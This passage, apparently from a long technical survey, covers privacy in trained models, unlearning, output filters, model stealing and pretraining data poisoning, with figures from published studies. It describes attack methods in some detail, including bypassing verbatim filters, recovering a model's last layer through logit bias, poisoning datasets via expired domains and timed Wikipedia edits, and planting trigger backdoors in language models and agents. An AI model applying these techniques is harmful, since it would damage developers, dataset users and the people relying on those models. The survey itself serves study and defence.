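| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may be unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. But its especially low score on general knowledge is an expected effect of differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, and that the training procedure can't distinguish obscure facts from private ones.

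Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained with differential privacy state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data, had it write articles on the same topics and checked each claim automatically. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about these topics. The noise added for privacy flattens the model's predictions, which leaves more probability for wrong words. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was often better for the private models, so a developer who checks only perplexity would miss the problem.

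No larger privately pretrained model appears to have followed VaultGemma, which Ramesh and colleagues still used as their example in September 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with many billions of weights, but it names only VaultGemma as privately pretrained. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), Google's Sinha presents fine-tuning on a company's own data as the next application.

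### One sequence is not one person

A per-sequence guarantee protects a person fully only if everything about them is in one sequence. For k sequences together, the standard result is a guarantee with ε multiplied by k. If five of VaultGemma's sequences mention someone's illness, ε rises from 2 to 10 for the five together, and e^ε rises from 7.4 to about 22,000. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) makes the same point about people who contribute several prompts to a training set.

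VaultGemma's developers split long documents across several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate item. With seven copies, ε rises to 14, and the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. The memorisation test suggests that the real leakage is far smaller than that guarantee allows, but Kandpal and colleagues were right to argue that private training still needs deduplication. If a dataset records who wrote what, a developer can instead clip and add noise for each person's data as a whole. Sinha and McKenna prefer this where it is possible, but web pages rarely come with such records, and a page's author is often not the person it describes.

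Most developers who use differential privacy apply it only to fine-tuning. A hospital might take a model that someone else pretrained on web text and fine-tune it privately on patient records. This protects the records but not the web text, and anything the model memorised from that text stays in the weights despite the noise added during fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in how well the model kept its knowledge from pretraining. Calling such a model "private" is therefore misleading unless the developer specifies which data is protected. Even "public" web text can include leaked records, and people who posted something for one audience may object to a model repeating it to another.

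Private training also does not protect the text that users send to the finished model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 fine-tuned at ε = 2, 4 and 8. The researchers used the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, to match all 1,500 new prompts to the right text at every setting. A company that stores hidden states has to protect them as carefully as embeddings.

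### Unlearning

Developers sometimes have to remove data after training, for instance when a person uses the right to erasure under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Retraining without the data is sure to remove its influence, but for a large model this can take as much computation as the original run. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result by adjusting the trained model's weights. A common method continues training to raise the loss on the text to be forgotten, while keeping the loss low on other text so that the model remains useful.

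A model can stop producing a text after unlearning and still encode it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of models to 4 bits after unlearning, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had moved the weights so little that rounding often undid the change.

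Further fine-tuning can also bring text back. Cooper describes how Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted passages from *New York Times* articles. This experiment did not directly test unlearning, because OpenAI had trained the model to act as an assistant, not to forget the articles.

A convincing test of unlearning would compare the model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on the text, but most models have no such counterpart. *Hubble* provides one and reports exactly how many times each text appeared in the training data, so Wei and colleagues propose it as a test bed for unlearning. Without a comparison model, developers who report successful unlearning should at least show that the text does not resurface after quantization and fine-tuning.

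### Output filters

An output filter compares what the model is about to output with a list of protected or training text and blocks any match, without changing the model's weights. It takes little compute, works immediately, and prevents ordinary users from receiving copied passages by accident.

Someone deliberately trying to extract memorised text can get around filters that block exact copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every word-for-word copy of training text. Prompts that asked for a slight change of style still produced near-verbatim copies of memorised text, and sometimes the original prompt was enough because the model continued with a small variation. A filter that also blocked approximate matches would catch more of these variations but would block more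 innocent text. Ahmed and colleagues' book extractions showed that commercial safeguards still had not solved the problem in 2025.

Filters can even help an attacker. If a filter blocks only training text, an attacker can test whether a passage was in the training data by asking the model to repeat it and checking whether the filter stops the output. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also run the model without the filter.

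### When does a model count as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous has far fewer duties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected the position that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

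The Opinion sets no numerical threshold but lists evidence that a developer can offer, including how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference and extraction. The case is harder to make when the weights are public, because an attacker has more means available and output filters offer little protection. A guarantee like VaultGemma's would be strong evidence, but it covers sequences and the Opinion concerns people, so a regulator would still want to know how often one person appears in the data.

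The Opinion also holds that if a developer illegally trained a model on personal data but the resulting model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, published more practical guidance on whether a model is anonymous, which advises developers to test their models by attacking them.

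## Stealing a model

Many papers call model theft "model extraction". A thief can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. To get the weights, a thief can try to calculate some of them from the answers, or break into the developer's systems and take the file that holds all of them. A model trained on the answers only needs to do the same job about as well, but each recovered weight has to match the original.

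### Copying a BERT service

A company might fine-tune BERT to tell positive sentences from negative ones and sell access through an API. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models of this kind without using any of the original training data. They sent the models text, recorded the answers and fine-tuned the public BERT on the resulting pairs. Some queries were sentences from Wikipedia, and others were random strings of words such as "remote Program finance add broader protection".

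Random words alone did not work for tasks with two related inputs, such as a passage and a question about it. For these tasks, Krishna and colleagues built each question from words in its passage and began it with a word such as "what". The results are percentages, except for the task of finding answers, which is scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
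|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | Training failed | 66.8 |

The last copy is worse than its accuracy suggests, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, the copy reached 72.7%. Returning only the chosen label, without probabilities, gave the service little protection, lowering the copy's accuracy from 91.4% to 91.3% on the first task and from 77.8% to 77.1% on the second.

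These attacks are cheap because the attacker starts with a public model that already handles language well. Krishna and colleagues repeated the question-answering attack with a small network that had no such pretraining. It scored 79.5 when trained on real questions with BERT's answers, but only 58.9 with the Wikipedia-based questions. The network was able to learn the task, but it could not also learn English from such strange questions.

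The copies do the original model's task but don't always give the same answers. On real questions, the overlap between the Wikipedia-based copy's answers and the original's was 86.6 out of 100. On new questions like the odd ones used to steal the model, it was 59.2.

A stolen copy can also help with other attacks, since the attacker can inspect its weights. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) describes using a copy of a BERT service to prepare adversarial examples against the original, and *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) describes using one to infer private attributes. One attack can also hinder another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites a result in which a backdoor in the original model made it harder to copy.

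### Copying image encoders

An encoder service returns embeddings, which give an attacker more information than labels do. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) tested both on models trained on CIFAR-10, using only photographs of house numbers as queries. A copy trained on the original's embeddings agreed with the original on 50.7% of test images, compared with 19.2% for a copy trained on its predicted labels.

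In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) train a new encoder f_s to reproduce the embeddings of the target encoder f_t on a small set D of the thief's own images. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} d\big(f_t(x),f_s(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} d\big(f_t(x),f_s(A(x))\big)$$

where d is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. The first term is small when the two encoders give each image nearly the same embedding. In the second term, A(x) is an altered version of the image, for example flipped or recoloured, and the copy has to give it the embedding that the target gave the unaltered image. The number λ sets the weight of the second term and was usually 20. If the target's embedding is (1, 0) and the copy gives (0.8, 0) for the image and (0.7, 0.4) for the altered version, the distances are 0.2 and 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 + 20 × 0.5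 = 10.2.

Comparing the copy's embedding with the target's embedding of the altered image would be more accurate, but it would take a new query for every alteration. Contrastive training makes the target's embeddings of the altered and unaltered images similar, so the thief can reuse the embedding of the unaltered image. In a test on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced queries from 252,500 to 2,500. A traffic-sign classifier built on the copy was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 79.1% for one built on a copy made with all 252,500 queries and 80.7% for one built on the target. Without the second term, accuracy was 51.5%.

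However, some of that accuracy was possible without the theft. Liu and colleagues trained an encoder on the same 2,500 images with SimCLR, without querying the target, and a classifier built on it was right 71.4% of the time. The queries therefore added about eight percentage points.

The same method worked on a commercial encoder from Clarifai, even though Liu and colleagues didn't know its design or training data. They sent it 5,000 images, at a total cost of $16. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 95% as accurate as those built on the original in four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. To copy CLIP's image encoder, they used 113,000 images and 54 hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI had used 592 processors for 432 hours to train the original. The copy reached at least 93% of the original's accuracy on the same four tasks, but these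 are narrow tests of an encoder that people use for almost any kind of picture.

**Cont-Steal**, the attack of Sha and colleagues, replaces the distance with a contrastive loss like SimCLR's. Each image in a batch gets two altered versions, one for the copy and one for the target. With s_i for the copy's embedding of image i and t_i for the target's, the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_k)/\tau)+\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau)}$$

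The numerator rewards the copy for placing an image close to the target's embedding of the same image. The first sum penalises it for placing the image close to the target's embeddings of other images, and the second for placing it close to its own embeddings of other images. The copy therefore learns how the target arranges images relative to one another more directly than it would by matching the target's embeddings one at a time.

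Cont-Steal did much better than matching embeddings one by one when the thief's images came from a different dataset than the target's training images. In one such test, a classifier built on the Cont-Steal copy was right 71.4% of the time, against 45.7% for one built on a copy trained by one-by-one matching. Sha and colleagues put the cost of stealing a SimCLR encoder at about $12, including $10 for queries, and the cost of training it at about $59. The saving is modest because the encoder was small. Training CLIP took several thousand times as much computing time as stealing it.

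### Recovering the weights themselves

Most of a language model's network turns the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, where h is the model's width. The last layer then multiplies this list by a table of weights W, with one row per token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score. A vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens and the hidden state only a few thousand numbers. The scores can't vary freely, because each list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same few thousand columns of W.

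A model with a five-word vocabulary and a width of two shows how this reveals the width. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "sat", (2, 1) for "ran" and (1, −1) for "the". A hidden state (a, b) then gives these words the scores a, b, a + b, 2a + b and a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden state | cat | dog | sat | ran | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
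| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An attacker sees the scores but not the hidden states. The third row of scores is the second minus the first, and every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two. Since only two rows are independent, the width is two. For a real model, the attacker collects somewhat more than h lists of scores and counts how many are independent, allowing for rounding errors.

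The attacker can recover W from the same scores, up to an ambiguity. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden state would leave all the scores unchanged. More generally, W and WG produce the same scores for any invertible h × h table G, if the hidden states change to compensate. The attacker therefore recovers WG without knowing G.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models. OpenAI's interface did not return raw scores. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias B to four tokens, the attacker forces them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the most likely. If y is a returned log-probability and z a raw score, then

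$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B$$

For example, if token i has a bias of 10 and the returned values are −0.1 for i and −4.1 for R, the raw score of i is 6 below that of R. Each query gives four such differences, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of each of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, and did not attempt it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently measured a width of at most about 4,600 to 4,650 for the same model in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths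 are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the measurement.

This was the first time anyone had extracted exact information about the weights of a deployed language model, but the attack recovered only the last layer, which is a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-weight version of Llama 1, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted.

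Even narrowing down G takes a lot of money and computation. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts all hidden states on a sphere, and the last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. The exact shape of the ellipsoid would reveal more about W. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that collecting enough outputs to find this shape would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's smallest model and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They extrapolated that calculating the shape for a model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years with current methods.

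OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues notified them. One suggested change was to stop customers from combining a bias with log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack still works because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, then work out its score from the bias needed. Removing the bias option would stop every method known in 2024, but developers use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words. By October 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

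Someone who takes the weight file gets the entire model and can run it without query limits or output filters, or fine-tune it to remove its refusals. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta offered Llama 1 only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Changing the interface doesn't prevent this kind of theft, so developers need ordinary computer security, such as restricting access to the file, encrypting it and limiting how much data can leave the servers. Partial access to the machines can also help a thief. Carlini and colleagues cite an attack in which a program on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

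### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but distilling someone else's model without the owner's consent is theft, or something like it. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

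Distillation is not in itself illegal, as Reuters explains in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). However, OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. A company that agrees to those terms and then trains a rival model on the outputs may therefore be in breach of contract without having committed a crime. Using false identities or stolen accounts to get access could break other laws. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, which is a fair description of the method but doesn't address the complaint about violating the terms of service.

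Sources also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A provider can see from its records that certain accounts sent many prompts, but not how much a rival's model improved as a result. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the provider's outputs and compare the two versions.

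The BERT experiments give some indirect support to the view that distillation is one factor among several. The small network without pretraining made a poor copy, while a thief who started from XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, made a better copy from the same BERT answers (89.2 compared with 86.1). So a company's gain from another model's outputs depends partly on how good its own model already is. But these were small models with one narrow task, and the thieves had only nonsensical questions. A company distilling a modern chatbot can ask sensible questions and collect long worked solutions, so the gain could be much larger.

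### Altered outputs and query limits

An encoder service can alter its embeddings slightly before returning them, to try to degrade a stolen copy without harming customers' results. Liu and colleagues tried keeping only the largest numbers in each embedding, rounding the numbers, and adding changes designed to mislead the thief's training. Rounding to one decimal place hurt customers more than thieves. On the CIFAR-10 encoder, it lowered the accuracy of a traffic-sign classifier from 80.7% to 72.9% when built on the original, and from 79.4% to 77.1% when built on the copy. Sha and colleagues found that random noise also hurt customers more. Their heaviest noise setting reduced the original's accuracy from 73.4% to 9.8%, but the copy's only to 41.0%.

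Liu and colleagues conclude that these defences cannot harm a copy without also harming the original, but one of their results is more encouraging. At a moderate strength, the calculated changes reduced the copy's accuracy to 71.1% while the original's stayed above 80%. The copy was then no better than what a thief could get from the same images without any queries, which was 71.4%. The result did not hold for encoders trained on two other datasets, and the defender in these tests knew exactly how the thief would train the copy, which a real provider would not.

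A thief may also be able to undo the changes with a four-step attack described in *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

1. Train many encoders of the thief's own (128 by default) on public images.
2. Apply each likely defence to their outputs, which gives pairs of clean and altered embeddings.
3. Train one classifier per defence to recognise it, and one network per defence to turn altered embeddings back into clean ones.
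4. Query the target, identify the defence, restore the embeddings and train the copy on them.

BESA helped most on handwritten digits when the service combined rounding with noise, raising the accuracy of a simple copying attack from 71.2% to 95.9%. Digits are the easiest images in the tests, and gains on photographs were smaller. StolenEncoder's accuracy, for instance, rose from 62.3% to 78.6% on CIFAR-10 when the service added noise, and from 69.4% to 74.3% on a subset of ImageNet when the service kept only the largest numbers.

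BESA still helped when Ren and colleagues tested it against defences it had not prepared for. On digits, when the service kept only the largest numbers in its outputs, BESA raised the simple attack's score from 57.4% to 64.5%. When BESA had prepared for that defence, the score rose from 79.7% to 97.2%. The gains are hard to compare because the scores without BESA differ between the two tests and should have been the same. Still, a provider can't rely on altering its outputs once thieves know roughly how it alters them.

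The problem with limiting queries is that honest customers often need more of them than attackers do. Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai $931.60 to train and test their four classifiers through its service, which is about 291,000 queries at $3.20 per thousand. Copying the encoder took 5,000 queries. A limit is more useful against last-layer recovery, which takes millions of queries, but an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

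A provider can instead look for suspicious queries. For models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished real queries from Wikipedia-based ones with 99.3% accuracy. If one query in a thousand came from a thief and the classifier erred equally often on both kinds, about seven in eight of its alarms would be false. The classifier also cannot catch a thief who sends ordinary text, which is easy to find for a task such as judging whether a sentence is positive.

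### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a mark that an owner plants in a model or its outputs to recognise copies later. Krishna and colleagues had their service give deliberately wrong answers to 0.1% of queries and record those answers. A copy trained for ten passes over the stolen data repeated 87.2% of the planted answers on the same sentence task, whereas a copy of an unmarked service gave 2.8% of them. The owner must query a copy to recognise it, so the method does not work if the thief keeps the copy private. A thief who expects a watermark may also be able to remove it by training the copy further on answers to different queries.

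A copy can learn a watermark only if the thief's queries activate it. Sha and colleagues marked an image encoder with a backdoor, so that classifiers built on it mislabelled pictures containing a trigger. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time with the original, 13.0% with a copy made with the Cont-Steal attack, and 9.5% with an unrelated encoder. The thief had queried the encoder with ordinary pictures, which rarely if ever reveal how it treats the trigger. Some trace of the watermark survived in a test on house numbers, where the trigger worked 30.3% of the time with the copy and 10.3% with the unrelated encoder, but that is weak evidence for an accusation of theft.

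Fingerprints are features that identify a model, and owners usually want them to survive small changes to it. A language model's ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call a signature, is a related kind of mark that owners don't have to plant. In their tests, outputs always lay far closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to any other model's, even when the other model was a copy of the same one saved slightly earlier in training. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) presents a signature based on how a model ranks tokens. It is just as sensitive to changes in the model, since any change to the weights alters it completely.

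Signatures could therefore expose someone who runs a stolen weight file unchanged, if the service returns enough detail about its probabilities. Light fine-tuning is enough to evade them. They also can't identify a distilled model, because it has its own last layer, so a company that suspects distillation has to look for evidence in its account records or in answers it marked beforehand.

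## Poisoning the pretraining data

Membership inference, extraction and theft take something from a finished model. Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are collecting training data. It can plant a backdoor, make the model mislabel a single photograph, or make it repeat a false claim to everyone. An attacker who can tamper with the finished weights doesn't need to poison the data, but most outsiders can't reach the weights. Wang and Luan cite evidence that poisoning also makes membership inference easier.

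### Getting into a web dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods an outsider could use to change it, both of which exploit how people distribute large datasets.

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy rules. Each user has to download the images separately. If the owner of a web domain lets its registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address, where it will be paired with the original caption. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Newer datasets were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker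 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because some domains had already expired during the nearly a year it took to collect the dataset.

To check that people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each list and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence of real attacks in the two datasets they examined.

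Their other method targets Wikipedia. Developers usually train on official copies of the encyclopedia, which for English come out twice a month. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit only has to last until the copying program reaches the page, since later corrections don't change the copy. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article i:

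$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

t₀ is the time at which the new copy starts, and the term in brackets is how long the program took to reach the same article last time. If it reached an article nine hours after starting on the 1st of the month, it will probably take about nine hours again on the 20th. Most predictions were accurate to within half an hour. About a third of the removals in Wikipedia's records came more than an hour after the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles, although account bans and editing limits would reduce that. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, and in one it was 25.3%.

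A dataset's maintainers can protect a list of images by adding a cryptographic hash for each one, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues notified them. But checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. Three datasets published after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the copying process.

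Comment sections reach far more websites than Wikipedia does. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many training datasets, and replaced existing comments with their own in saved copies of the pages. They then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset:

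$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. An attacker who chose pages blindly would therefore have to try about 190,000 to get 250 into the dataset. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments. Someone who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the sites accepted every comment. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues did not test whether live sites would accept the comments, and spam protection would probably stop many. Advertisements did not work because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

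### A few images among millions

Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that an attacker can poison a model like CLIP with very little data. The attacker picks a photograph and a wrong label, such as "basketball", and adds several copies of the photograph to the dataset, each with a different caption about basketball. Training then moves the photograph's embedding towards those captions.

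The captions have to differ because CLIP trains its image and text encoders together. If the photograph had only one caption, training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's, without changing the image encoder. Moving the photograph's embedding is easier than moving the embeddings of many different captions.

In a dataset of 3 million pairs, three poisoned pairs made the model give the photograph the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. In a different dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs worked 20% of the time. Both attacks poisoned one pair in a million, but the second succeeded half as often, so the size or content of the clean data made some difference here.

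A backdoor takes more poisoned examples because it has to work on any image. Carlini and Terzis added a small checkerboard patch to many different photographs and gave them all captions about the target label. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, or 0.01%, the patch made the model choose that label about half the time. The encoder had learned to rely on the patch and give little weight to the rest of the image. Two unrelated photographs had an average similarity of 0.78 with the patch, compared with about 0.1 without it. In some cases, the backdoor worked when a user classified images by comparing them with captions but failed when the user trained a separate classifier on the embeddings, so it does not always carry over to a downstream model.

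An attacker who buys expired domains can't change the dataset's captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for images in LAION-400M whose captions already named the object they wanted, on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack changed the label the model gave the chosen photograph in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless photograph as indecent worked in over 90% of cases.

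### A share of the text or a number of documents?

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) was the first study to poison language models during pretraining and then test the finished chatbots. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 100 million (0.1%) of which were poison. Most of the poison was invented chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant misbehaved. One backdoor made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its confidential instructions, and a third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests.

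They then turned the models into chatbots in the usual way, first with fine-tuning on example conversations and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The gibberish and repetition backdoors survived, and the gibberish one worked on up to 100% of prompts. The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues also tried the gibberish attack with less poison, and it still worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

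They argued that poisoning 0.1% of the data was realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data source and an attacker could alter 6.5% of it, or nearly 0.3% of the whole. That argument is weaker for newer datasets such as Dolma 3, where Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents (though the 4.3% figure counts tokens). A fixed share also becomes harder to supply as datasets grow. For Gemma 2's 13 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 13 billion tokens, several times the length of the Wikipedia text that BERT trained on. So if attacks needed a fixed share of the data, the largest models would be the safest.

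Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models. They used four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave each about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They poisoned each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 or 500 documents, and trained each resulting setup three times with different random seeds.

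Every poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues gave it the openings of 300 unseen texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They considered text visibly degraded if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

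The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and

$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx0.0000016=0.00016\%$$

The last column of this table shows how many documents of the same length would make up the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents in a 0.1% share |
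|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, the older assumption overstates the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. The backdoors also appeared during training after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. One plausible reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to change what the model has learned about the trigger.

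Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour by continuing to train a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights on data in which the poisoned samples switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed roughly 50 to 90 poisoned ones to switch languages more than 80% of the time.

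These results are strong evidence that researchers should consider the number of poisoned documents and not just their percentage of the data, but 250 isn't a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach a model, and it is easy to notice. The pretrained models were never turned into chatbots. The largest dataset was also 50 times smaller than Gemma 2's, so nobody knows whether the number stays constant at the scale of the leading models.

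### Other behaviours, other numbers

Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they give very different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, testing a backdoor that makes the model secretly use a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever their share of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Extra clean data did not prevent the backdoor and helped hide it, because the model learned from the clean examples to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

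In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could replace that program at any time.

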